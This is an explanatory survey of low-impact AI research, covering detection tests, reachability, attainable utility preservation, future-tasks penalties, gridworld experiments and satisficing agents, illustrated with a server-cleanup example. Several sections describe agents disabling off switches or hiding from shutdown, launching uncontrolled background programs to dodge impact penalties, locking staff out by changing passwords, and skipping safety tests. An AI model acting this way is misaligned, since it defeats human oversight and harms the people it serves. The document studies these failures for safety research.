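Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a test based on detection. Suppose someone lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. Given a partial description of this person and all the evidence available today, nobody could say whether they existed. Their impact on the world is probably now too small to distinguish from random variation. An AI would pass the same test if an observer perhaps fifty years later could not tell whether it had been switched on.

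The observer is an idealised version of the AI's own reasoning, with unlimited computing power and access to everything in the world at that later time. Such an observer might always find some trace, however little the AI did. So Armstrong and Levinstein let the observer see only a random fraction ρ of the data and increase ρ until the expected ratio

P(data | AI on) / P(data | AI off), or its inverse, exceeds 10

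R is the fraction at which this happens. Suppose the world's entire record consists of 10,000 coin tosses, and the AI's presence changes the chance of heads from 50 percent to 60 percent. In the world with the AI on, the expected ratio grows by 4 percent with each toss and passes 10 after 59 tosses, so R is about 0.006. If the AI changes the chance only to 51 percent, detection takes about 5,760 tosses and R is 0.58. A high R therefore means a low impact. The general objective subtracts R as a penalty, so this version of R would have to be added instead, or the objective would reward the agent for making its presence easier to detect.

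Random sampling limits the effect of a conspicuous but trivial trace. A note saying "the AI was on" would immediately reveal the AI's presence, but a small sample would probably miss it. A small sample would probably also miss the loss of one research archive. The test measures how widely an AI's traces spread, so it is better at detecting an AI that reorganises the world than one that destroys something small and valuable.

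### A twitch and a planned hurricane

Because the weather is chaotic, almost anything an agent does changes which storms occur next year. Suppose that exactly one of 100 regions will have a hurricane, and that each is equally likely. If the agent twitches, the hurricane's location a year later and its location without the twitch are in effect two independent draws, which have a 99% chance of differing. If the agent instead steers the hurricane to a region of its choice, that region also has a 99% chance of differing from the one the hurricane would otherwise have hit. If the distance is 1 when the regions differ and 0 when they match, the expected distance is 0.99 in both cases.

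Total variation distinguishes the twitch from the planned hurricane. The twitch leaves every region with a 1 percent chance of being hit, so its total variation is 0. The planned hurricane raises one region's chance to 100 percent and lowers the other 99 to zero, which gives ½ × (0.99 + 99 × 0.01) = 0.99. *The mathematics of reduced impact* requires estimating each probability before subtracting. Someone who estimates the difference directly will get a large number even for the twitch, because they know the hurricane will move but not where.

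The philosopher Brett Park explains why the probabilities stay the same. As Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, describes it, a tornado can depend on whether a butterfly flapped its wings, although its probability is the same either way. "The butterfly flaps" covers many slightly different movements, some of which lead to a tornado. "The butterfly doesn't flap" also covers many possibilities, and about the same proportion of these lead to a tornado. Over time, both sets of possibilities spread through all the states the weather can take, like a drop of ink in a glass of water:

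P(tornado at time t | flap) → P(tornado), as t → ∞

The result holds only if, as Park requires, the probabilities of the different movements don't vary too sharply in a way tailored to a particular outcome. An agent planning a hurricane would violate this condition, because it would find the few movements that lead to one and choose among them. So a twitch counts toward the distance between the distributions only if the agent chooses it and can predict the outcome.

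The comments on Armstrong's 2012 post contain a long dispute about whether such predictions are possible. As an analogy, one commenter described a hurricane that happens if an odd number of a million small events occur, so that changing any one event changes the outcome. But if the agent knows each of the other events with only 99.999 percent certainty, its uncertainty adds up, and changing one event moves the probability of a hurricane by only about two in a billion.

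A user called Wedrifid replied that one predictable chain of consequences is enough to cause trouble. Suppose researchers ask an AI whether a certain program ever halts, and the answer would prove a theorem. The AI foresees that the theorem will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because the researchers would then see how important the question is. An AI that has to minimise its impact may then take drastic action to prevent the consequences. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of an AI that foresees its answer will make a researcher leave their partner, and goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. These examples show that excusing unforeseeable effects doesn't help with the foreseeable consequences of a useful answer, though they don't refute the claim about hurricanes.

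*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* tries to avoid both problems by making everything unpredictable. The disciple works in a box surrounded by a chaotic cloud of antimatter gas. Halfway through the hour, a random event decides whether it receives its program, and at the end of the hour a bomb destroys the box and everything in it. The penalty compares only what happens at least two hours after the start. The disciple could leave the box and take over the universe, but the master could foresee that and would be penalised for it. If the disciple makes a paperclip and stays in the box, the master can't predict any later difference, so the penalty is zero.

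If the master is better at predicting chaos than Armstrong expected, even the paperclip has a foreseeable effect, and the master is more likely to do nothing. Armstrong considers this a great safety feature. A commenter suggested that the disciple might take over the universe very carefully, so that nobody learned about the paperclip. Armstrong answered that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict, whether or not people notice. The set-up produces nothing useful, since the paperclip is destroyed with the box. Armstrong left that problem for later.

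Some weather would remain unpredictable even to a more intelligent forecaster. AI Impacts notes that chaos theory can show that no intelligence can reliably predict certain things if it starts with a little uncertainty. Park adds that the full equations for fluids imply a stricter limit, a time beyond which no forecast can reach, however precise the initial data. But within that time, a better forecaster can foresee more of the effects of its actions, so it has more ways to steer the weather and more of its harmless actions count against it.

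### A poison whose victims nobody can name

If only foreseeable differences count, an agent might be allowed to release environmental poisons as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Arbital raises this concern and suggests that the approach may confuse the agent's model of the world with the world itself.

The measured effect of a poison depends on which probabilities the agent compares. Suppose a city of a million people has about 10,000 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 100, and a factory run by the agent releases a poison that will kill 100 more. Each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so comparing residents one at a time shows no larger change. But the agent can predict the rise in total deaths, even though it can't predict who the victims will be. The distribution of yearly deaths shifts by one standard deviation, which gives a total variation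 distance of 0.38 and a KL divergence of 0.5.

So the poison counts if the measure includes the number of deaths, but total variation and KL still reflect the harm poorly. In a country with 100 times as many people, about a million die each year, with a typical variation of 1,000. The same 100 deaths now give a total variation of 0.04 and a KL divergence of 0.005. KL is quadratic for small changes, so the KL penalty is a hundredth of what it was in the smaller country, although the poison kills as many people. The Wasserstein distance, with the difference in deaths as the distance between futures, is 100 in both countries, which is a good reason to prefer it here, even though someone has to tell the agent to count deaths.

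The case is harder when the agent doesn't know whether the chemical is poisonous. In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong argued that an AI can't plan a takeover if it can't foresee any difference the takeover would make. This is a good answer to deliberate harm, since a plan relies on its predicted results. It doesn't cover carelessness, because the factory's agent releases the chemical as waste and doesn't rely on its effects.

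The penalty may even discourage an agent from learning what its actions will do. Suppose a new additive is equally likely to increase yearly deaths by 100 or to reduce them by 100. Using it doesn't change the average number of deaths the agent predicts, so the additive has little measured impact. If the agent tests the additive first, it will learn which effect to expect, and either result raises the penalty for using the additive, so an agent that intends to use it anyway has a reason to skip the test.

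A possible remedy is to use the idealised observer from Armstrong and Levinstein's detection test. Before they turn to random samples, they have the AI estimate how far apart an unlimited reasoner's two predictions would be. An unlimited reasoner could probably work out from chemistry whether the additive is poisonous, so the agent would expect a large difference, and therefore a penalty, whether or not it tested the additive. The path of next year's hurricane depends on details of the air that nobody has measured, so even an unlimited reasoner would give similar predictions with and without the twitch. The measure could then count the poisoning but not the change in the weather. However, the agent has to guess what such a reasoner would conclude, and if it does not suspect that the additive might be harmful, it will guess that there is no difference.

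## Distance measured by what can still be achieved

The distances so far compare what two futures contain or how probable they are. Another family of measures compares what an agent can still do in each. On the department's server, plan A deletes caches that can be rebuilt, and plan B deletes an archive that can't. These measures therefore rank plan A as the smaller change, even if no one gives the archive a special weight.

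### Money on the Moon

Alexander Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that measuring impact by comparing states of the world was a mistake from the start. Turner admits to first asking which things have a high impact, instead of why they seem to, and then substituting an easier question, how different two world states are. In Turner's view, an event has a high impact on someone if it changes how well they can achieve their goals. Losing your keys or being locked in a room changes very little physically but greatly changes what you can do next. Most physical changes don't matter, although an event can't matter without one.

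In a comment under the post, Kaj Sotala builds on an earlier example of Turner's. If a pile of money is fifty steps away in any direction, its owner can walk over and spend it. Moving the money to the Moon would prevent that. Moving it from there to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would make no further difference to what the owner can buy, even though the second move is about 100 million times as long as the first.

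Another commenter, Ricardo Meneghin, replied that a useful agent doesn't represent the world in kilometres or atoms. It ignores the air it displaces and represents people in detail if they matter to its plans, so distances in its own representation might be good enough. But such a representation reflects what matters for the agent's task, and an agent that only has to free disk space has little reason to distinguish an archive from a cache.

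A commenter called riceissa objected that if impact is a change in what *people* can achieve, the agent seems to need a detailed understanding of their goals. Matthew Barnett answered that a slightly wrong list of goals would probably do less damage in an impact measure than in the agent's main objective. People can also misjudge what they can achieve. TurnTrout agrees that an agent protecting people's estimates might distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate.

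The measures researchers have tested avoid both difficulties by using the *agent's* abilities instead. Turner calls this a proxy in an earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The agent and the department can read the archive only if it exists, so when the agent loses the ability to read it, the department usually does too.

### Whether the agent can get back

The simplest such measure is *unreachability*, the difficulty of returning to the reference state. Let N(x; y) be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes slower routes count for less. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

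R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)], over all policies

This is 1 if the agent is already at y, γ if it needs one step, and 0 if it can never get there. The distance of a state s from the reference r is then

d(s, r) = 1 − R(s; r)

Suppose a description of the server records only whether the caches and the archive exist, which gives four possible states. The agent can delete either item in one step and rebuild the caches in one step, but it cannot restore the archive. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

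| The agent starts from | Both exist | Archive only | Caches only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: nothing deleted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Plan A: caches deleted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Plan B: archive deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both items exist in the reference state, so plan A has a distance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and plan B has a distance of 1. If γ is 1, time doesn't count and plan A has a distance of zero.

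Any irreversible change has the maximum unreachability, which is 1. Krakovna and colleagues note that breaking one vase therefore gets the same score as breaking a hundred. Suppose that freeing the space on the server writes a permanent line in a log. The agent can then never return to the exact reference state, so both plans have a distance of 1 and the agent has no reason to spare the archive.

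### Relative reachability

To distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones, Krakovna and colleagues compare access to every state, not just the reference. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of access:

d(s, r) = average over all states x of max(R(r; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Plan A makes two of the four states harder to reach. The agent loses 0.1 of its access to the state with both items and 0.09 of its access to the state with only the caches, so the distance is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. Plan B removes all access to the two states that contain the archive, so the distance is (1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.475. A permanent log entry no longer hides this difference, because the agent loses the states without the entry under both plans but loses every state with the archive only under plan B.

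The average still has an upper limit. Suppose the server holds ten files that nobody can replace, and time doesn't count. Deleting one makes half of all states unreachable, because each state either contains that file or doesn't. Deleting two makes three quarters unreachable, and deleting nine makes 99.8 percent unreachable, so deleting the tenth adds almost nothing. The measure also gives every irreplaceable file the same importance, so losing an old log with unique timestamps counts as much as losing ten years of measurements.

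Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would give the archive more protection than the log, but it requires the human judgements that the measure seemed to avoid.

The number of states is another problem, because the exact method compares reachability between all pairs of states. If each of the 40,000 cache files can be present or absent, the server has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹²⁰⁴¹. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states, which a person or a learning procedure must choose.

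### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. Turner and colleagues give the agent a list of auxiliary goals, each a reward function that scores what happens. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could get on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

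penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task and λ sets how much impact counts against that reward. Dividing by the total score available after doing nothing removes the effect of the units. The penalty sums differences between listed features, as in the earlier measures, but each feature is now an ability.

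The table gives invented scores for three auxiliary goals on the server. Running another large simulation starts with a low score because the disk is nearly full. Plan C rents an extra disk. The last two columns show the changes divided by 22, the total for doing nothing.

| Action | Analyse the archive | Serve web pages quickly | Run another simulation | All changes | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
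| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A: delete caches | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| B: delete archive | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| C: rent a disk | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.27 | 0 |

If the task is worth 1 and λ is 1, plan C scores 0.73, plan A 0.68 and plan B 0.27. Renting scores highest because none of the three goals requires money. If the department added a goal such as buying new equipment, the agent might prefer to delete the caches.

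In their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of the gridworlds. They argue that this works because abilities tend to rise and fall together. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it can no longer make any of the products that need the machine, so almost any list of goals will include one that becomes harder to achieve.

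Random goals still depend on how the designer describes the world. If the designer describes the server as a list of files, a random goal is as likely to involve the old log as the archive. Turner and colleagues also suggest using goals somewhat relevant to the agent's work. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, to clean and to make products, and then reusing what it learned to calculate penalties in a more ambitious job. For a server agent, the earlier jobs could include restoring backups and answering researchers' requests for data.

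### Gains of ability

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP counts gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in one form:

d(s, r) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(Vᵢ(r) − Vᵢ(s))

Vᵢ measures how well the agent can reach state i or pursue goal i, and wᵢ is a weight. Setting f(x) = max(x, 0) counts only losses, while f(x) = |x| counts both losses and gains. A designer can use either f whether Vᵢ measures reaching states or pursuing goals.

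The penalty should cover gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with an agent that expects people to shut it down. If it hides in the factory, it keeps abilities that it would have lost, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise hiding. A measure that counts changes in both directions penalises the difference between staying on and being shut down. *Towards a New Impact Measure* applies the same reasoning to power in general. Turning the whole planet into paperclips causes a loss, because it uses up resources that other goals need, and acquiring the means to do so is a gain, because it makes the agent better at almost every goal.

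Penalising gains provides this protection, but it can also discourage desirable changes more than penalising losses does, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. In the table, plan A changes the three scores by 7 points in total, and 6 of those points come from making room for another simulation, as the department asked.

### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a measure from a reason for avoiding side effects: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The *future-tasks* method therefore rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state from which it can carry out a randomly chosen later task. Let P(i) be the probability of task i and Nᵢ(s) the number of steps it takes from state s. In the basic version, an agent that finishes in state s receives

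β × Σᵢ P(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where β sets the importance of later tasks. Suppose each later task asks the agent to bring about one of the four server states, all equally likely, and β is 1. Doing nothing then earns (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.9025. Plan A also earns 0.9025, while plan B earns 0.475.

To remove the incentive to interfere, the improved version adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the reference state and pursues the same later task. Whichever agent finishes first waits for the other, so the reward becomes

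β × Σᵢ P(i) E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(r))]

Doing nothing still earns 0.9025, but plan A now earns 0.855 and plan B earns 0.4275. Compared with doing nothing, the plans lose 0.0475 and 0.475, the same distances that relative reachability gave. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives whenever the world is deterministic.

The future-tasks method gives the weights a clearer meaning, because P(i) is the probability that someone will want task i. An administrator could estimate some of these probabilities from the server's records, for example by checking how often researchers open each archive. These weights would still undervalue a file that people rarely need but that matters greatly when they do.

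Chance weakens the protection against interference. Suppose the later task requires an old tape that is readable half the time. The formula treats the two agents' attempts as independent, so both succeed only a quarter of the time. If the agent replaces the tape with one that always works, its own attempt always succeeds, and both succeed half the time. The agent can therefore earn more by departing from the default, even when it has no task. Replacing a tape is harmless, but the same incentive could lead an agent to remove other people's influence on an uncertain process. Krakovna and colleagues list worlds with chance among the problems for later work.

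### The gridworld experiments

Between 2018 and 2020, both groups tested these measures in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error, while most of Turner and colleagues' agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. The agents received a reward for reaching a goal or rescuing an object. A separate score, hidden from the agents, recorded whether they had caused damage on the way.

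In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility with three reference futures. They used the sushi restaurant to test for interference and the vase on the conveyor belt to test for offsetting. In a third room, a box blocks the way to the goal. Taking the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

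| Reference | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | relative reachability and AUP interfere | no offsetting | only unreachability fails |
| Never acted | no interference | most versions put the vase back | only unreachability fails |
| Stepwise inaction | no interference | no offsetting | only unreachability fails |

Unreachability avoided interfering with the sushi only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. It failed in the box room for much the same reason. Both routes there are irreversible, because after moving the box to the right and back, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it.

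In the vase room, the agent's behavior also depended on how the distance was defined. With the never-acted reference, every version of the distance that counted gains as well as losses led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses and ignored time. Lifting the vase is reversible, so there was no penalty for the agent to remove by putting it back.

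These results show how well each measure can perform under favourable conditions, because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths for every combination and kept the one with the best hidden score. Someone who doesn't already know which behaviour is correct couldn't choose the strength that way.

Turner and colleagues used five rooms. One had a crate and another had a vase, like those above. The other three had a person walking back and forth in the agent's way, an off switch that the agent could disable, and a pallet that the agent should allow to reach a person. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary goals.

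| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with stepwise inaction and rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP without rollouts | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP with never-acted reference | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
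| AUP counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The version of relative reachability tested used the never-acted reference and counted only losses, so the last row does not show that attainable utility is better than reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and counted gains as well as losses. Their results favour those two choices, whichever kind of ability the designer measures.

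The two groups' results for the off switch only partly agree. When the reference was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, both found that an agent disables the switch under a relative reachability penalty that counts only losses, and leaves it alone under an AUP penalty that also counts gains. When the reference was the starting state, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but none of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left it alone because disabling it is irreversible. Since the groups built their agents differently, these gridworld experiments don't show which group's finding would hold more generally.

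For the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues added versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which an agent collects coins and can get them faster by pushing boxes into positions where they get stuck. Collecting a coin already made the start unreachable, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return there did no better than one without that reward, and left two boxes stuck in the smaller game and three in the larger one. The exact future-tasks method left none stuck in the smaller game but ran out of memory on the larger one.

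They also trained a small neural network to estimate the future-task reward. Using this estimate, the agent caused 0.53 side effects per game with two boxes and 1.04 with three. In the sushi restaurant, adding the reference reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per game. The approximation kept much of the exact method's benefit but was less reliable, even though these games are tiny compared with a server.

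### What researchers have tested since

These experiments predate agents built from language models, which read email and operate software. Turner and others later tried AUP in a larger game called SafeLife, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions, with a penalty that adjusts during use.

In robotics, *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) uses an idea similar to future tasks. A robot's first task is to move block A to a red region, and its second is to move block B to a blue one. A planner that plans only for the current task moves another block, F, out of the way into the blue region, and then has to move it again for the second task. A planner that also estimates the effort later tasks will take moves F somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort at first. This method avoids side effects that make the robot's own work harder,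 but gives it no reason to avoid those that harm only other people.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a related measure, *empowerment*, to language models. Empowerment is how strongly an agent's actions can determine the future, measured in units of information. The paper proposes using it to evaluate agents without writing a goal for each test, and recommends combining it with explicit safety checks. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained why a fall in empowerment is a poor measure of side effects. If an agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase there instead, it loses some options and gains others, so its empowerment may stay the same even though the vase breaks.

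*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office software tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an action that the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. This happened even in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions were the main cause, with a rate of 38.8 percent, compared with an average of 8.4 percent for the other kinds of trap.

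The benchmark checks whether an action is authorised, which is different from whether it preserves the agent's abilities. An agent that sends a confidential message to the wrong person can still do nearly everything it could do before. An ability measure would detect the harm only if the agent's world model included what the recipient now knows and some state or auxiliary goal depended on that knowledge.

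Some practical tools also distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, in a much simpler form. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes advisory labels that a server can attach to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". On the department's server, both methods could stop plan B without calculating a distance. But a label on the delete command can't show which files have copies.

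### Abilities that the agent gives to something else

An agent can avoid most of the penalty by keeping its own abilities unchanged and giving new ones to something it builds. Armstrong developed this objection to AUP and related measures, and Naiff and Goel review it. Suppose the server agent starts a background program that has full administrator rights, works on the agent's task and ignores the agent's later instructions. The agent's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals hardly changes, so it receives almost no penalty. With stepwise inaction, the reference also includes whatever the program does afterwards, because the program would keep running even if the agent did nothing.

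This works only if the agent does not control the program, since otherwise the program's abilities would count as the agent's. Creating the program must also carry little penalty. Naiff and Goel report that Armstrong found these conditions easy enough to meet. The agent may not need to build anything, because it could persuade a person to act for it.

The objection applies to limits on *gaining* ability, but not directly to limits on *losing* it, because if the program deletes the archive, the agent can no longer read it either. But Naiff and Goel add that a powerful agent can have a large impact while keeping all its options. Suppose the agent changes every password in the department. It can still read all the files and could restore the old passwords in a single step, so relative reachability hardly changes. But nobody else can log in, so the agent's abilities are no longer a good proxy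 for the department's.

Turner proved in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that an agent can't change how well it can pursue its own goal without also changing how well it can pursue some other goal. If the measure includes every possible goal, building a helper must therefore have some impact. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the second change, and a list of 30 random goals may not include the affected goal.

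One reply is to return to distances between world states. Naiff and Goel point out that Armstrong and Levinstein's list of measurements doesn't depend on who causes a change, so building a helper makes no difference to it. If the list includes how many people can log in, it also detects the changed passwords. But this approach brings back the problems of choosing features and weights that Turner wanted to avoid.

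Nayebi's 2025 paper on agents that accept correction instead gives the agent five ranked objectives, with low impact fourth, just above the task. Any agent it creates must inherit all five. This requirement blocks the background program as long as the agent can't create programs in some other way. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules, for example after an attacker has rewritten its objectives. Checking a limited number of steps remains feasible.

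Nayebi's measure of impact also differs from the original AUP. With b for the agent's beliefs about the world before an action and b′ for its beliefs afterwards, the penalty is

(1 / k) × Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|, summed over k auxiliary functions

Each uᵢ scores a state of the world from 0 to 1, whereas in the original version the agent calculates the best score it could achieve through its later actions. One function could be 1 if the archive exists, and another 1 if the off switch works. If the agent is certain that both are true and then deletes the archive, the penalty is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A third function could record whether the staff can log in, so the designer can include people's abilities directly, but has to think of them, as with any list of features. Changes that would have happened anyway can also add to the penalty, because the formula compares the world before and after the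 action.

The ranking depends on large differences in weight. Nayebi requires the weight on impact to exceed 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the most the task can be worth and c is the size of penalty that must override it. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. In the one-round version, the best policy is always to wait for human approval, so the theorem relies heavily on the person who approves the action. The multi-round version counts any step with a positive impact penalty as a failure. The server agent's auxiliary functions would therefore have to leave out free disk space, because otherwise doing what the department asked would break the rule.

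## Choosing the closest acceptable future

Nayebi's agent gives impact a far larger weight than its task. A designer can also turn one of the two into a limit and let the agent optimise the other. Let p(π) be the probability that a policy π completes the task, and d(π) its distance from the reference future. The main rules for choosing a policy are then:

| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Least distance | minimises d(π) among policies with p(π) ≥ p₀ |
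| Weighted distance | maximises p(π) − λd(π) |
| Distance budget | maximises p(π) among policies with d(π) ≤ D |

The least-distance rule is to choose the closest acceptable future. It includes a required probability of success, p₀, because hardly any plan is certain to work.

### The price of near-certainty

Suppose plan A, deleting the caches on the department's server, frees the space in time in 95 percent of cases. In 4 percent, other users fill the space again before six o'clock. In 0.9 percent, running programs keep the cache files locked, and in 0.09 percent the power fails. In the last 0.01 percent, the administrator switches the agent off before it has finished. Each larger plan below removes one more of these causes of failure. The distances are invented and represent disruption to the department.

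| Plan | Chance of success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| D: do nothing | 0% | 0 |
| A: delete the caches | 95% | 10 |
| F: also block everyone's uploads until six | 99% | 50 |
| G: also stop every other program on the server | 99.9% | 400 |
| H: also divert the building's emergency power to the server | 99.99% | 5,000 |

If the department requires a 95 percent chance of success, the least-distance rule selects plan A. If it requires 99.99 percent, the rule selects plan H, which is 500 times as far from an ordinary evening. Common causes of failure are often easy to remove, but the rare ones lie in the agent's surroundings, so removing them requires the agent to control more of its surroundings. At 99.999 percent, the only cause of failure left is that the administrator might switch the agent off.

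The article *soft optimizer* gives an extreme case of this reasoning. Suppose an AI's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Even with this seemingly modest goal, a 0.9999 chance of a pink car ranks above a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more certain that at least one car is pink, that is the highest-scoring plan.

### Where the three rules agree and differ

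On the server, a required probability of 99 percent, a weight λ of 0.0005 and a budget of 100 all lead to plan F. The rules can agree because each further gain in success requires more distance per percentage point than the one before. As long as that holds, a designer can use any of the rules to reach any plan in the table by adjusting that rule's one number.

Another plan, J, blocks only large uploads and gives a 97 percent chance of success at a distance of 40. The least-distance rule selects it if the department requires a 96 percent chance of success, and so does a budget of 45. But no weight λ selects it, because it scores higher than plan A only if λ is below 0.00067 and higher than plan F only if λ is above 0.002.

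The rules differ much more when no mild plan exists. If only plans D and H are available, an agent that must reach a 95 percent chance of success carries out plan H, however distant it is. An agent with a weighted distance does nothing, because success is worth at most 1, so it never accepts a distance above 1/λ, which is 2,000 here. The budget also excludes plan H. However, an agent with a budget has no reason to stay below its limit, and will go from a distance of 50 to 100 to raise its chance of success by a thousandth of a percentage point.

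Finding a good λ by trial and error is risky. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a λ so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it in small steps. They warn that a million steps might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. On the server, this happens if plans A, F and J are unavailable. The agent does nothing until λ falls to about 0.0025, and then it stops every program on the machine.

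The penalty can also be so large that it dominates the AI's decisions. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. For example, a scenario with a probability of one in a trillion and a penalty of 10²⁰ adds 100 million to the expected penalty, which outweighs anything that could happen on an ordinary day. To avoid this, Arbital requires that the penalty not grow faster than the probability shrinks.

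### Goals that many policies can meet

A designer might try to remove the pressure towards certainty by accepting any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. As *soft optimizer* points out, this permits mild plans but doesn't exclude a plan whose probability of success is 0.99999999. The least-distance rule would prefer the mild plan, provided that the distance ranks the two correctly.

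SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise anything about the state of the world, also limits success from above. Its agents have an *aspiration*, which is a target value or interval for some expected total, such as the number of apples they bring home. A maximising agent usually has a single best policy, or a few equivalent ones, but many policies can bring home exactly 14 apples on average, and even more can average between 13 and 15. The designer can use this freedom to prefer safe policies.

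The basic algorithm repeats these steps, with E for the current target:

1. For each available action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that could follow it. This is the action's feasible range.
2. Give each action its own target, which is E if E lies within the range and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action with a target E⁻ at or below E, and one with a target E⁺ at or above E.
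4. Take the second action with probability (E − E⁻) / (E⁺ − E⁻), and otherwise the first. If both targets equal E, either action will do.
5. Observe the new state and set the next target at the same relative position in that state's range.

In the project's example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. Walking always gets it to the market in time, public transport does so two times out of three, and staying at home brings nothing. At the market, the agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. The range is 3 to 6 apples for walking and exactly 0 for staying at home, so their targets are 3 and 0. The agent walks and buys one pack with probability 2.5/3, or five times in six, and otherwise stays at home.

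Public transport has a range of 2 to 4, so its target is 2.5 itself, a quarter of the way up. If the agent takes public transport and reaches the market, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so the agent buys a second pack one time in four. The agent again averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

SatisfIA's researchers prove that the algorithm always meets a feasible target on average if the world model predicts the probabilities correctly and the task can never return to an earlier state. They prove a similar result for target intervals. But an acceptable average can include terrible outcomes. They warn that an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the average temperature is right. In the server example, an agent with a target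 of 95 percent could carry out plan H with a probability of about 95.01 percent and otherwise do nothing. Its expected distance would be about 4,750, compared with 10 for plan A.

So the safety of the design depends on which actions the agent picks in step 3. The project tested some simple measures on an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One measure keeps each action's target near the middle of its feasible range, and another keeps the day's harvest away from its extremes. Both were meant to prevent extreme actions.

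| What the agent minimises | Apples harvested on each of the seven days |
|---|---|
| Target far from the middle of its range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extreme harvest today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple by the last day |

All three versions still harvest the maximum on at least one day. The researchers blame this on measures that look only one step ahead, and propose replacing them with measures that cover the rest of the task. *Disordering potential* is the greatest uncertainty about the course of events that the agent could cause if it tried. *Terminal state distance* is

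E[d(final state, starting state)]

for some distance d between states. This is an impact measure with the starting state as its reference, so it also counts the changes that other people make.

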